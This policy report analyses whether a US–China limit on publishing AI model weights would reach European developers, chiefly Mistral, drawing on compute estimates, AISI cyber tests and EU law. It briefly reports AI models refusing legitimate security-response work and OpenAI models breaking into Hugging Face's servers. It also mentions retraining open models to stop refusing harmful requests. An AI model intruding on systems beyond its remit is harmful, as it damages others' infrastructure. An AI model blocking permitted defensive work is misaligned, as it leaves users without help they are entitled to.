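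One can estimate the cluster's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in training, and the training time. If each Grace Blackwell chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second, and Mistral achieved 40 percent of that, the 3,800 chips would perform about 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second, or 3.3 × 10^23 a day. They would reach 10^25, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in about 30 days, and about 2 × 10^25 in two months.

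Another way to estimate Large 4's training compute is from the size of the model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per training token. With 49 billion active parameters, that is 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token, so Large 4 would have reached 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. With 52 billion active parameters, it would have taken about 32 trillion.

The two methods agree on 2 × 10^25 operations only if Mistral trained on about 67 trillion tokens, nearly twice the roughly 36 trillion that Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models in 2025. If Mistral used about as much data as Alibaba, its training compute was close to 10^25 operations, and its chips averaged only about 20 percent of their peak speed over the two months. The total is probably between 1 and 2 × 10^25. The three weeks of further training between the preview and the release would add a little to it.

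### Whether a release limit would cover Large 4

A threshold of 10^26 operations, the level in President Biden's 2023 order, would not cover Large 4. At 40 percent of peak speed, Mistral's 3,800 chips would take about ten months to perform that many. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 newer Nvidia chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. Even if each were no faster than the chips that trained Large 4, they would reach 10^26 in about twelve weeks. If Mistral gets those chips running, a threshold at that level will soon cover its next models.

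It is harder to predict where a capability threshold would fall. The United States and China would have little reason to set it below the level of models that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral's current models are well short of a limit just above that model's general ability. But the two governments are more likely to worry about a specific danger such as cyberattacks, and in that area Large 4 is only six points behind the best Chinese open model in Mistral's chart. Mistral's next large model could plausibly cross a limit based on such a danger.

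### The lag in months

Test scores show which model is ahead, but measuring the lag in time requires finding the older closed model that a new open model matches and comparing their release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cybersecurity in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months.

AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran the models in simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack on their own. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert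 would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It could widen again, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen in April 2026, and its researchers don't claim that open models will match them as quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes later tests as consistent with the four-to-seven-month estimate.

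All of these open models were Chinese, and AISI's comparison predates Large 4. A rough estimate for Europe therefore has to combine AISI's estimate with the Cyber Index, where Large 4 scores above Kimi K3, whose developer had planned to release the weights at the end of July, and below an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That would put Mistral up to three months behind the Chinese leaders, and so roughly four to ten months behind the closed frontier. This figure is uncertain because it combines two different sets of tests and because refusals may have lowered Kimi K3's score.

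Europe's lag in general ability is probably longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the best open models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall. Mistral is a further 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. It gained 21 points on the same index between Medium 3.5 in April 2026 and Large 4 in October. At that pace, it would match Kimi K3.1 Pro in about six months, which puts its total lag behind closed models at 10 to 14 months. But a single jump, made partly by building a much bigger model, is weak evidence of a steady pace.

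### What a European release would cost a deal

A release limit is meant to postpone the day when anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability. Without a deal, open weights with that ability would appear about four to seven months after the first closed model to have it, if AISI's estimate still holds. With a deal that leaves Europe out, they would appear when a European developer published them, L months after the closed model. The deal would therefore delay their release by L months minus those four to seven.

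| Europe's lag (L) | Delay gained if open models would otherwise trail by 4 months | Delay gained if they would otherwise trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 14 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

If Europe trails the frontier by six months, the United States and China would give up their open releases but delay comparable open models by two months at most. If Europe trails by 18 months, the delay would be roughly a year. AISI values such a delay because it gives defenders time to prepare.

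How much a European release would weaken the deal also depends on who would publish next. Suppose Europe joined the limit and the next developer outside it trailed the closed frontier by 24 months. That developer might be in the United Arab Emirates, where the Institute of Foundation Models has an open model that scores 18 on the Intelligence Index. If European developers trailed the frontier by six months, a European release would make the weights public 18 months earlier than if Europe had joined. If they trailed by 18 months, it would do so only six months earlier. The United States and China would therefore gain most from including Europe when European developers were close behind the frontier, which is also when a deal without Europe would achieve least.

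This calculation counts every published model equally. A single European release might do less harm than several Chinese ones if it were harder to run or worse at the dangerous task. However, anyone could train the European model further.

### Whether the lag would grow

Europe's current lag is a poor guide to its lag under a US–China deal, because European developers now rely on other developers' open models. Mistral, for example, offers its customers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alongside its own Large 4. If China withheld the successors to the GLM models, Mistral would have to offer models of its own in their place.

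Large 4 itself is less clearly dependent on Chinese work. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure, with a clear record of its origins. If so, Mistral didn't start from anyone else's weights, but it could still have learned from other developers' methods or trained on their models' outputs. The design does have a Chinese precedent in a January 2024 DeepSeek paper, which described networks made of many small experts, some of which are always active. Mistral might have reached the same design alone, but that would have taken time and failed experiments.

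A release limit would not remove all of this help. It would cover weights, so Chinese companies could keep publishing papers, although they might become more secretive once their best models were closed. They could also keep releasing weights for models below the limit. A European developer could then study and distil from free models almost as strong as the limit allowed, and would need to improve on them only slightly to exceed it. Losing access to the strongest Chinese weights would matter more as the frontier moved further above the limit.

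A European company could also try to distil from closed American models, but that might not help much with cybersecurity. The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests distillation as a possible reason the model trails American ones by so much at exploiting software flaws. Perhaps this is because closed models refuse many such tasks, so a developer can't collect good examples from them. AISI, by contrast, met few refusals from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For this skill, a European developer might lose more if new Chinese weights disappeared than if it lost access to American services.

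There is also evidence that Mistral can improve its models without a stronger model as a teacher. Between the preview and the release, three weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28 to 41 percent. In this training, a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour whatever worked. It needs computing power and tasks that software can check. A stronger model helps but isn't essential. Mistral says the gains show no sign of slowing. Maier objects that this is a forecast and that three weeks is too short to settle it.

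Nobody has measured how much slower European progress would be without these inputs, but the effect of a given slowdown can be calculated. Suppose Europe starts eight months behind the closed frontier, near the upper end of the rough estimate for cybersecurity, and then progresses at the frontier's pace, three-quarters of it, or half of it.

| Europe's pace compared with the frontier | Lag for abilities that exist when the deal begins | Lag for abilities that appear a year later |
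|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 11 months | 15 months |
| Half | 16 months | 28 months |

At half the pace, Europe would need 16 months to make eight months' worth of progress, and the frontier would keep moving in the meantime. A slowdown would therefore have a modest effect at first and a large one later. Open models would have trailed the frontier by four to seven months even without a deal. A deal that excluded Europe would therefore delay open access to the abilities frontier models had when it began by a further one to four months if European progress didn't slow, and by nine to twelve months if its pace halved.

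A slowdown to half the frontier's pace seems too pessimistic for the first year, because Mistral trains its own models and would still have every model already published. That slowdown becomes more likely later, as those models age and Chinese companies grow used to keeping their methods private. But even at half the frontier's pace, a European developer would need only 16 months to reach a limit fixed at the level of the best closed model on the day the deal began.

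## Whether European law would allow publication

European law would probably let a developer publish a model above the release limit if the developer could justify the risk. No EU rule bans publishing weights or requires a licence to do so. But the developer of a model this strong would first have to assess its dangers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to ask developers to withdraw a model and to fine those that refuse.

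### Why the deal itself would not bind Europe

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. This rule is in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, and under Article 35 an outside state takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing. Neither the United States nor France has ratified the convention, but the rule binds both as customary international law. A parallel 1986 convention extends it to international organisations such as the EU. According to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a chapter in a legal commentary, the drafters hardly disputed the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

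A treaty rule can bind countries outside the treaty as custom once states in general follow it and regard it as law, but a year or two of restraint by two countries would not be enough. The UN Security Council could act faster. It can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China could jointly propose a similar resolution on AI weights, but France or Britain could veto it as a permanent member.

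So the limit would reach European developers only through European law, or through the kinds of American pressure that don't depend on it.

### Open models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Any language model near the frontier easily qualifies.

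A developer places such a model on the EU market by uploading it to a public repository where people in the EU can download it, even if the download is free. The developer, rather than the hosting site, is responsible for compliance.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out four basic duties and exempts open-source models from two of them. The other duties in the table apply only to systemic-risk models, the most capable class of general-purpose model.

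| Duty | Free and open-source model | Open weights under a restrictive licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
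| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Licences that allow only research or require companies with many users to pay don't qualify. The developer may still sell optional support, check users' identities for security, and include narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

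The exemption rests on transparency, since publishing a model reveals much of what the paperwork would contain. Publication lets outsiders examine a dangerous model but doesn't make it less dangerous, and under Recital 104 of the EU AI Act, an open licence isn't enough to exempt a systemic-risk model from its obligations.

### When a model poses systemic risk

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations. Mistral Large 4 probably exceeded that threshold, and Mistral still published its weights in October. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

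European developers might be able to escape the systemic-risk classification because their models lag behind the best. The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a moving standard, and a developer may present evidence that its model falls short of it. A company several months behind the best closed models could plausibly try this. If the Commission agreed, the model would lose the classification and, with a suitable licence, regain the open-source exemption.

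The developer would have to prove that its model posed no systemic risk, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the evidence. It couldn't rely on safeguards, because the Commission regards a dangerous model as a systemic risk even with safeguards. The Commission could also designate the model later on other grounds. The developer's argument would be awkward to make just after two governments had agreed that weights at that level were too dangerous to publish.

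The compute threshold may also change. Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. A higher threshold would exempt some European developers from the presumption, but a model that matched the most advanced ones would still be classified as a model with systemic risk.

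### What the developer must do before release

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the wording of the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Developers must test their models, including by trying to defeat the safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and intrusion. The article doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release.

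Most of the relevant developers, including Mistral, have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that spells out how to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security. A developer that hasn't signed must find another way to show that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

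Under the Code, the developer defines tiers of capability for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and explains which tiers would be acceptable and why. It then tests the model and estimates the harm the model could do, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users can defeat safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may release the model after writing a report for the AI Office that justifies the decision. Otherwise it must hold the model back, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

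This is harder for open weights. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, including by further training, and the developer must consider how it releases the model. In practice, the developer would have to show that the model was acceptable even after someone had trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, which offers some protection after release. Another option in the Code is to keep the weights private at first and give access only to vetted users.

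A US–China deal could change the result of the assessment even if the model and the law stayed the same. The Code lets a developer consider what other models on the market can do, so today a developer can point to comparable Chinese weights. Under a deal, there might be no comparable weights above the release limit, and the developer would then have to justify the full risk of making the model's abilities public.

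The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available for download. A European model above the limit might not qualify, so its developer would have to protect the weights from theft until it published them.

The Code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. An executive who thinks his rivals exaggerate the dangers, as Mistral's Arthur Mensch does, could accept more risk and defend that choice in the report. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to challenge his judgment.

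### How the Commission could intervene

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office may now demand information, examine a model, require changes that reduce risk and, in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal talks its "first tool of choice" and says it expects to intensify them.

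The Act calls a demand to pull a model a "request", but the European Commission may fine a developer that refuses. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would therefore be €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €60 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. The developer has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

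The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", without listing more specific conditions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the AI Office's most extreme measure. In a milder outcome, similar to a settlement in competition law, the developer offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. For instance, a developer might promise to keep the weights private for six months while vetted companies fix the flaws the model could find.

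Whether the Commission could block a first release is less certain. Withdrawal and recall apply only to a model already on the market, and a developer could argue that restriction does too. The Commission has a good counterargument, because the duty to reduce risk begins during development and would mean little if nobody could enforce it until the weights were public. But the powers are only four months old, and the question is untested.

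A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus changed other parts of the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the package postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, prohibited some additional practices and expanded the AI Office's role. The Office now generally supervises AI products as well as models when the same corporate group makes both, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The Commission's updated texts of Articles 53, 93 and 101 show no amendments, so the rules on publishing weights and the power to seek a recall have not changed.

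### What a recall could achieve

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure meant to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. None of this is possible for weights that other people have already downloaded. Their developer could only delete its own files, stop selling access and ask hosting sites to remove copies.

Law-abiding users such as European banks and public bodies would probably stop using a recalled model, and its developer would lose their business. Criminals and hostile governments could keep using their copies, so a recall would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, which is the main reason for a release limit. The power to order a recall matters more as a threat before release, because a developer that values its European customers has reason to take it seriously.

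### Export control

The EU could also restrict publication through export control. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) contains the main law on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Making software available online to people outside the EU counts as exporting it, so a developer would need a licence to upload weights that were on the control list.

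That list, Annex I, had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models after its revision in November 2025. It covers software specially designed to control or deliver programs that break into computers, and that entry might apply to a model built for hacking. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking.

Even if the EU listed weights, the regulation would exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning material already available with no restrictions on passing it on, apart from copyright. This exemption clearly covers people who repost published weights, but it may not cover the first publisher, because the weights are not available until the upload.

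A Dutch dispute about bird flu research raised the same problem. In 2012 the government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published research on how the H5N1 virus could spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received it. In 2013 a district court ruled that he had needed the licence, and rejected his argument that the exceptions for public-domain information and basic research applied. An appeal court set the judgment aside two years later on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

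Member states can add their own controls. Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* notes that the regulation permits export restrictions on public security and human rights grounds. Article 9 lets a national government ban exports of an unlisted item, or require a licence for them, on these grounds. In 2024, France imposed national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. It could do the same for weights above a stated level and write the rule to cover first publication expressly.

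Governments can also require a licence for a particular export of an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses. If tests showed that a model could help people make biological weapons, French officials might use this power within days. But the power depends on some link between the export and a weapons programme, which is difficult to show when a developer offers the same file to everyone.

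### How the EU could adopt a release limit

If European governments wanted to join the deal, or copy it, they would have several legal routes.

| Route | What it could do | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| National export control | Require a licence to publish weights from one country | Weeks or months |
| New entry in Annex I | Require a licence throughout the EU | About 11 months for items in the 2025 revision |
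| Delegated act under the AI Act | Change which models count as systemic-risk models | At least three months in normal circumstances |
| New EU legislation | Ban publication above the limit | Eight months to nearly five years, judging by recent laws |

The Commission can add items to Annex I by delegated act, but only in line with commitments that the EU or its members have accepted under international export-control arrangements or treaties. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists the December 2024 list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls, as one source for the latest revision. The changes from that list took effect in the EU in November 2025.

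A deal between Washington and Beijing would not create a European commitment for the Commission to implement. The Wassenaar Arrangement could create one, but it decides by consensus, and its members include Russia but not China. Ratifying the US–China agreement would be simpler for the EU, if the agreement were a treaty it could join. If the two governments acted only through their own domestic laws, the EU would probably need new legislation.

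The Commission has sometimes moved faster. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* describes a 2022 delegated act that responded to the attack on Ukraine by removing Russia from the destinations covered by the EU's general export licences. That act changed where exporters could send items already on the control list but did not add items to it.

Under the AI Act, a delegated act could bring more models into the systemic-risk class, but it couldn't ban their publication. According to a European Commission FAQ, only the legislative procedure can generally amend the Act, but the systemic-risk threshold is one of the exceptions.

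New legislation could take almost any form, but its timing is hard to predict. The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The original AI Act took more than three years to come into force, and the current dual-use regulation took nearly five from proposal to signature. The omnibus was easier to pass because it postponed many rules that companies wanted postponed. Banning Europe's most prominent AI developer from publishing its best models would meet more resistance.

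These delays are about as long as Europe's lag. A European developer might need 8 to 16 months to reach a limit fixed at the level of today's best closed model. A law passed as quickly as the omnibus could be in force by then, but one that took as long as the original AI Act would come about two years too late, and a national control might be needed in the meantime.

### Freedom of expression

A developer could challenge any of these measures as a violation of free expression. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to share information "regardless of frontiers". The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar guarantee, which also applies in Britain and Switzerland.

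A court would first have to decide whether publishing weights is expression. Weights are billions of numbers that hardly anyone can read, and people download them mainly to run the model. But researchers also study them, and publishing them is a way of sharing scientific results. American courts faced a similar question about encryption code in the 1990s, but European law has no settled answer for model weights.

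Even if weights are protected, governments may restrict their publication to protect national security or public safety. Any restriction must have a basis in law and be proportionate. A narrow rule based on tests of dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than a compute threshold, which would also cover harmless models. A court might also ask why a six-month delay or a requirement to vet users would not be enough.

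The Spycatcher case suggests that timing would matter. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights considered British orders that had stopped newspapers from printing a former intelligence officer's revelations. The court accepted the orders for the period before his book appeared in the United States, but not afterwards, when the information was no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a government would have a stronger case for stopping a first release than for punishing people who shared weights that were already online. But the government could argue that weights differ from secrets, because each new user of a dangerous model might add to the harm.

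### Britain and Switzerland

A developer can't avoid the AI Act just by moving to London or Zurich. The Act is not domestic law in Britain or Switzerland, but it applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market. A British company that let people in the EU download its systemic-risk model would have the same duties as a French one and would also need a representative in the EU.

To stay outside the Act, the company would have to exclude the EU explicitly in the model's licence and probably block downloads there. Europeans would still get copies through other people, but the company could argue that it had not supplied the EU market. A Paris developer could in principle do the same, because the Act covers models put on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. That would be a strange choice for a company that sells itself as Europe's alternative to American AI, and the Act would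 apply if the company used the model in its own products in the EU.

Britain has no general law on publishing AI models. Its export controls have a similar public-domain exception, and ministers can extend the control list by order, as they did for quantum computers in 2024. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use this power to regulate making information generally available to the public, or communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. A developer would argue that weights are information, and ministers would have to justify the restriction. The EU's dual-use regulation also applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the British government notice *New dual use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021).

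Switzerland also has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government decided in 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and otherwise to regulate mainly sector by sector. Swiss export controls largely follow Wassenaar and similar lists, so they do not currently cover general-purpose weights, but the government can amend them by ordinance. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a large open model that took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

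Both countries therefore place fewer duties on a publisher than the EU does. But both could restrict a release faster, because neither government would have to negotiate with 26 others.

### A developer in Paris

Suppose a Paris company plans to publish the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and expects the model to exceed the release limit. Training will take two months. The company will then preview the model and improve it for another three weeks before release, as Mistral did with Large 4.

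The company must first notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training the model will take more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so this duty can apply before training begins. On this schedule, the Commission would have at least nine weeks' notice of the release. If the company has signed the Code, it must complete its risk framework within four weeks of the notification and no later than two weeks before release.

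During training, the company tests the model at planned intervals and talks to the AI Office. Before publishing, it completes the full risk assessment and writes its report. The US–China release limit has no legal force in France, but it would matter as evidence in that assessment. If American and Chinese officials had published tests showing that models at this level could carry out serious cyberattacks, the company would have to explain why its model was acceptable. It could more easily dismiss the limit as protection for closed models if the two governments had kept their reasons secret.

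The company itself could stop the release if it found the risk unacceptable. So could the AI Office, which could ask for the test results, examine the model and request that the company restrict it. The company would normally have at least ten working days to respond, less in an emergency, so the AI Office could act within the three-week preview if it had prepared its case. It would have to base that case on the AI Act, under which annoying Washington and Beijing or undermining their deal is not a ground for restricting a model.

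The French government has more freedom. Before the upload, it could impose a national export control and refuse a licence on public security grounds, which it would largely define itself. The company could ask an administrative court for an emergency ruling, which French judges can give within 48 hours when a fundamental freedom is at stake. Other EU governments could urge France to act, but they have no direct power to stop an export from there. The American and Chinese governments could not enforce their agreement in a French court, though American export law might give the United States other ways to intervene.

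If nobody acts in time, the company may publish as soon as it completes its assessment and report, because the Act imposes no waiting period. The Commission could later fine it for a poor assessment and request a recall, but other people would still have their copies. A company that ignored the rules could publish sooner, and if its annual turnover was below €500 million, the largest fine for that breach would be €15 million.

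## What European developers would gain or lose by publishing

A US–China release limit would make a strong European open model more valuable, but its developer might earn more by keeping the weights private. Many business customers want a model that nobody else can switch off, and a company can sell them one under a private licence without publishing the weights. Mistral has licensed models this way before, but it has also published weights that it reportedly knew could help attackers, so either choice would be consistent with its past behaviour.

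### How free weights earn money

Anyone can download Mistral Large 4 for free, but running the full version takes eight top-end Nvidia chips and people who know how to operate them. Many customers would rather pay to use a hosted copy, for which Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

Most of Mistral's customers, though, run its models in their own data centres and cloud accounts, according to the company's August 2026 post *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Mistral can charge these customers for installation, support and customisation. Its Forge product lets customers train models on their own data with the same tools Mistral used for Large 4. Mistral also earns revenue from business licences and subscriptions to its chat assistant, according to Maddyness, a French outlet that covers start-ups.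 Its customers also include governments, such as France, whose defence ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral at the end of 2025.

Mistral's main sales argument is that open weights protect customers from losing access. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that "business continuity" is the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. The American order that shut off Anthropic's new models in June showed them this risk. Stock is right that nobody can take back a downloaded file, but a bank that uses Large 4 through Mistral's servers still depends on Mistral unless it has the chips to run the model itself. Owning the file also doesn't guarantee updates.

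If a developer publishes a model's weights, a cloud company that paid nothing for the training could sell access to the same model more cheaply. Mistral's licence for Large 4 lets people use, alter and pass on the model, and build it into products they sell, but companies that sell hosted models need Mistral's permission for any commercial use. Moonshot has a similar condition for Kimi K3, but it applies only to companies with revenue above $20 million. Mistral's restriction probably means that Large 4 isn't "free and open-source" under the AI Act. Mistral loses little by this, since a systemic-risk model gets no exemption anyway.

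### Money and plans

Mistral reported annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and contracts projected over a full year) of €300 million in September 2025, according to Maddyness. VentureBeat reported that it set a revenue target of €1 billion for 2026. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, about 21 times its 2026 revenue target. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, and counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC.

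Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, a hundred times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4. A gigawatt of AI data centres costs tens of billions of euros, far more than the company has raised. So it is asking large customers to commit for several years to "European Compute Units", which give them access to the capacity it builds. Mistral can use those commitments to justify further construction.

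A company that sells computing has a reason to support free models, including other companies', because customers will rent more chips to run them as they become more useful. This helps explain why Mistral began hosting Z.ai's GLM models in August. But Stock has publicly questioned whether Chinese open models can be trusted. He told Nolan that somebody could adjust such a model to leak a company's secrets, and that China might restrict exports of its models. Hosting GLM in Europe keeps customers' data away from Chinese servers, but it would not remove a hidden flaw from the weights.

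The GLM models also compete with Mistral's own, and a deal would stop Z.ai from publishing their strongest successors.

### If open competition disappeared

If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing models above the limit, some customers would badly want a replacement. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the site's security team first tried to respond with Anthropic's closed models, but they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, Nolan reports. If a similar attack happened a few years into a deal, the only open model strong enough to help might be European.

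In July 2026, American companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed a public letter warning that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The signatories were lobbying against restrictions, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Still, a customer that has built its systems around open weights can't easily switch to a closed service, and would look for another publisher.

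Demand for models above the limit would probably start small. Models below it would still be free, and a company that uses AI to sort invoices or answer customers' questions doesn't need more capable ones. But if the limit stayed fixed while closed models improved, more customers would become dissatisfied with the free models and want something closer to the frontier.

Mistral's recent price cuts suggest how much competition matters now. The preview version of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan. By the time Mistral released the weights three weeks later, it had cut its prices by about half. A customer that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back would have paid about $2,200 at the old prices and now pays $1,120. Mistral may have found cheaper ways to run the model, but it also faced cheaper rivals. A deal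 would remove that pressure for work that needed a model above the limit. The prices of closed American services would then limit what Mistral could charge, since customers would pay only so much extra for control.

Publishing could also bring Mistral prestige. The company is unlikely to have the world's best model soon, but under a deal it could have the best open one by default. Researchers would study it, programmers would build tools for it first, and some engineers would rather work on it than on a closed model. Mistral has publicly committed to releasing its models openly, so it would also lose some goodwill if it kept its best one back.

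### Why a company might keep its best model private

The opposite prediction is that a deal would give Mistral less reason to publish. In March 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, presented open source as a way to beat richer competitors (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). A company that trails its rivals gains less from secrecy. If Mistral had kept Large 4 closed, customers who wanted their own copy of a model could have taken a stronger one from Moonshot for free. A deal would remove that alternative, so Mistral could charge for models that it now has to give away.

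Scarcity probably raises the reward for publishing, which the haven argument depends on, but it could raise the reward for withholding by more. To take an invented example, suppose a company would earn €300 million a year from its best model if it published the weights and €200 million if it didn't, because many customers would choose free Chinese models instead. With those models gone, it might earn €500 million by publishing and €700 million by withholding. Publishing would then be more profitable than it is today but less profitable than withholding.

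Private licences make withholding more attractive, because they give customers most of what open weights offer.

| | Published weights | Private licence | Access through the owner's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers run the model if the owner stops supplying it? | Yes | Yes, if the contract allows it | No |
| Can people use it without paying? | Yes | Only after a leak | No |
| Can outside researchers examine the weights? | Yes | Only with permission | No |
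| Would a release limit forbid it? | Yes | Probably not | No |

A private licence would also keep the developer out of a dispute with Washington and Beijing, unless the two governments wrote the limit to cover private transfers. But each company that licensed a model above the limit would be another place it could leak from. In January 2024 someone at one of Mistral's early customers put an unreleased model online, which Mensch confirmed was a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

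A developer could also publish some models and keep others closed. In June 2025 Mistral published Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and kept the larger Magistral Medium closed. Under a deal, a developer could publish a model just below the limit and license a stronger one privately. It would keep its reputation for openness and most of its income from large customers.

A company could also sell a model privately until its successor was ready, then release the old weights to attract developers. If Mistral waited six months to do that, a European lag of ten months would become 16. The delay would help the United States and China, but only for a while, because the older model could still exceed a fixed limit when it was released.

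### What Mistral has kept back

Mistral has never had a firm rule about openness, as its licences show. Mistral's *Model weights*, a page from October 2025, lists models under three licences and offers companies commercial ones. The research licence lets people experiment with a model, but any other use needs permission, which Mistral can refuse at its sole discretion. The European Open Source AI Index lists Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, and notes that Mistral published nothing about the model's training data. The table's entries for the 2025 models that Mistral kept closed come from a copy of Wikipedia's list of Mistral models.

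| Model | Date | Who could use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Anyone |
| Codestral | May 2024 | Anyone, but not in commercial products |
| Mistral Large 2 (updated) | November 2024 | Researchers, and companies that bought a licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Companies with a contract for private deployment |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Nobody outside Mistral without a contract |
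| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Anyone |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Anyone except sellers of hosted models, who need permission |

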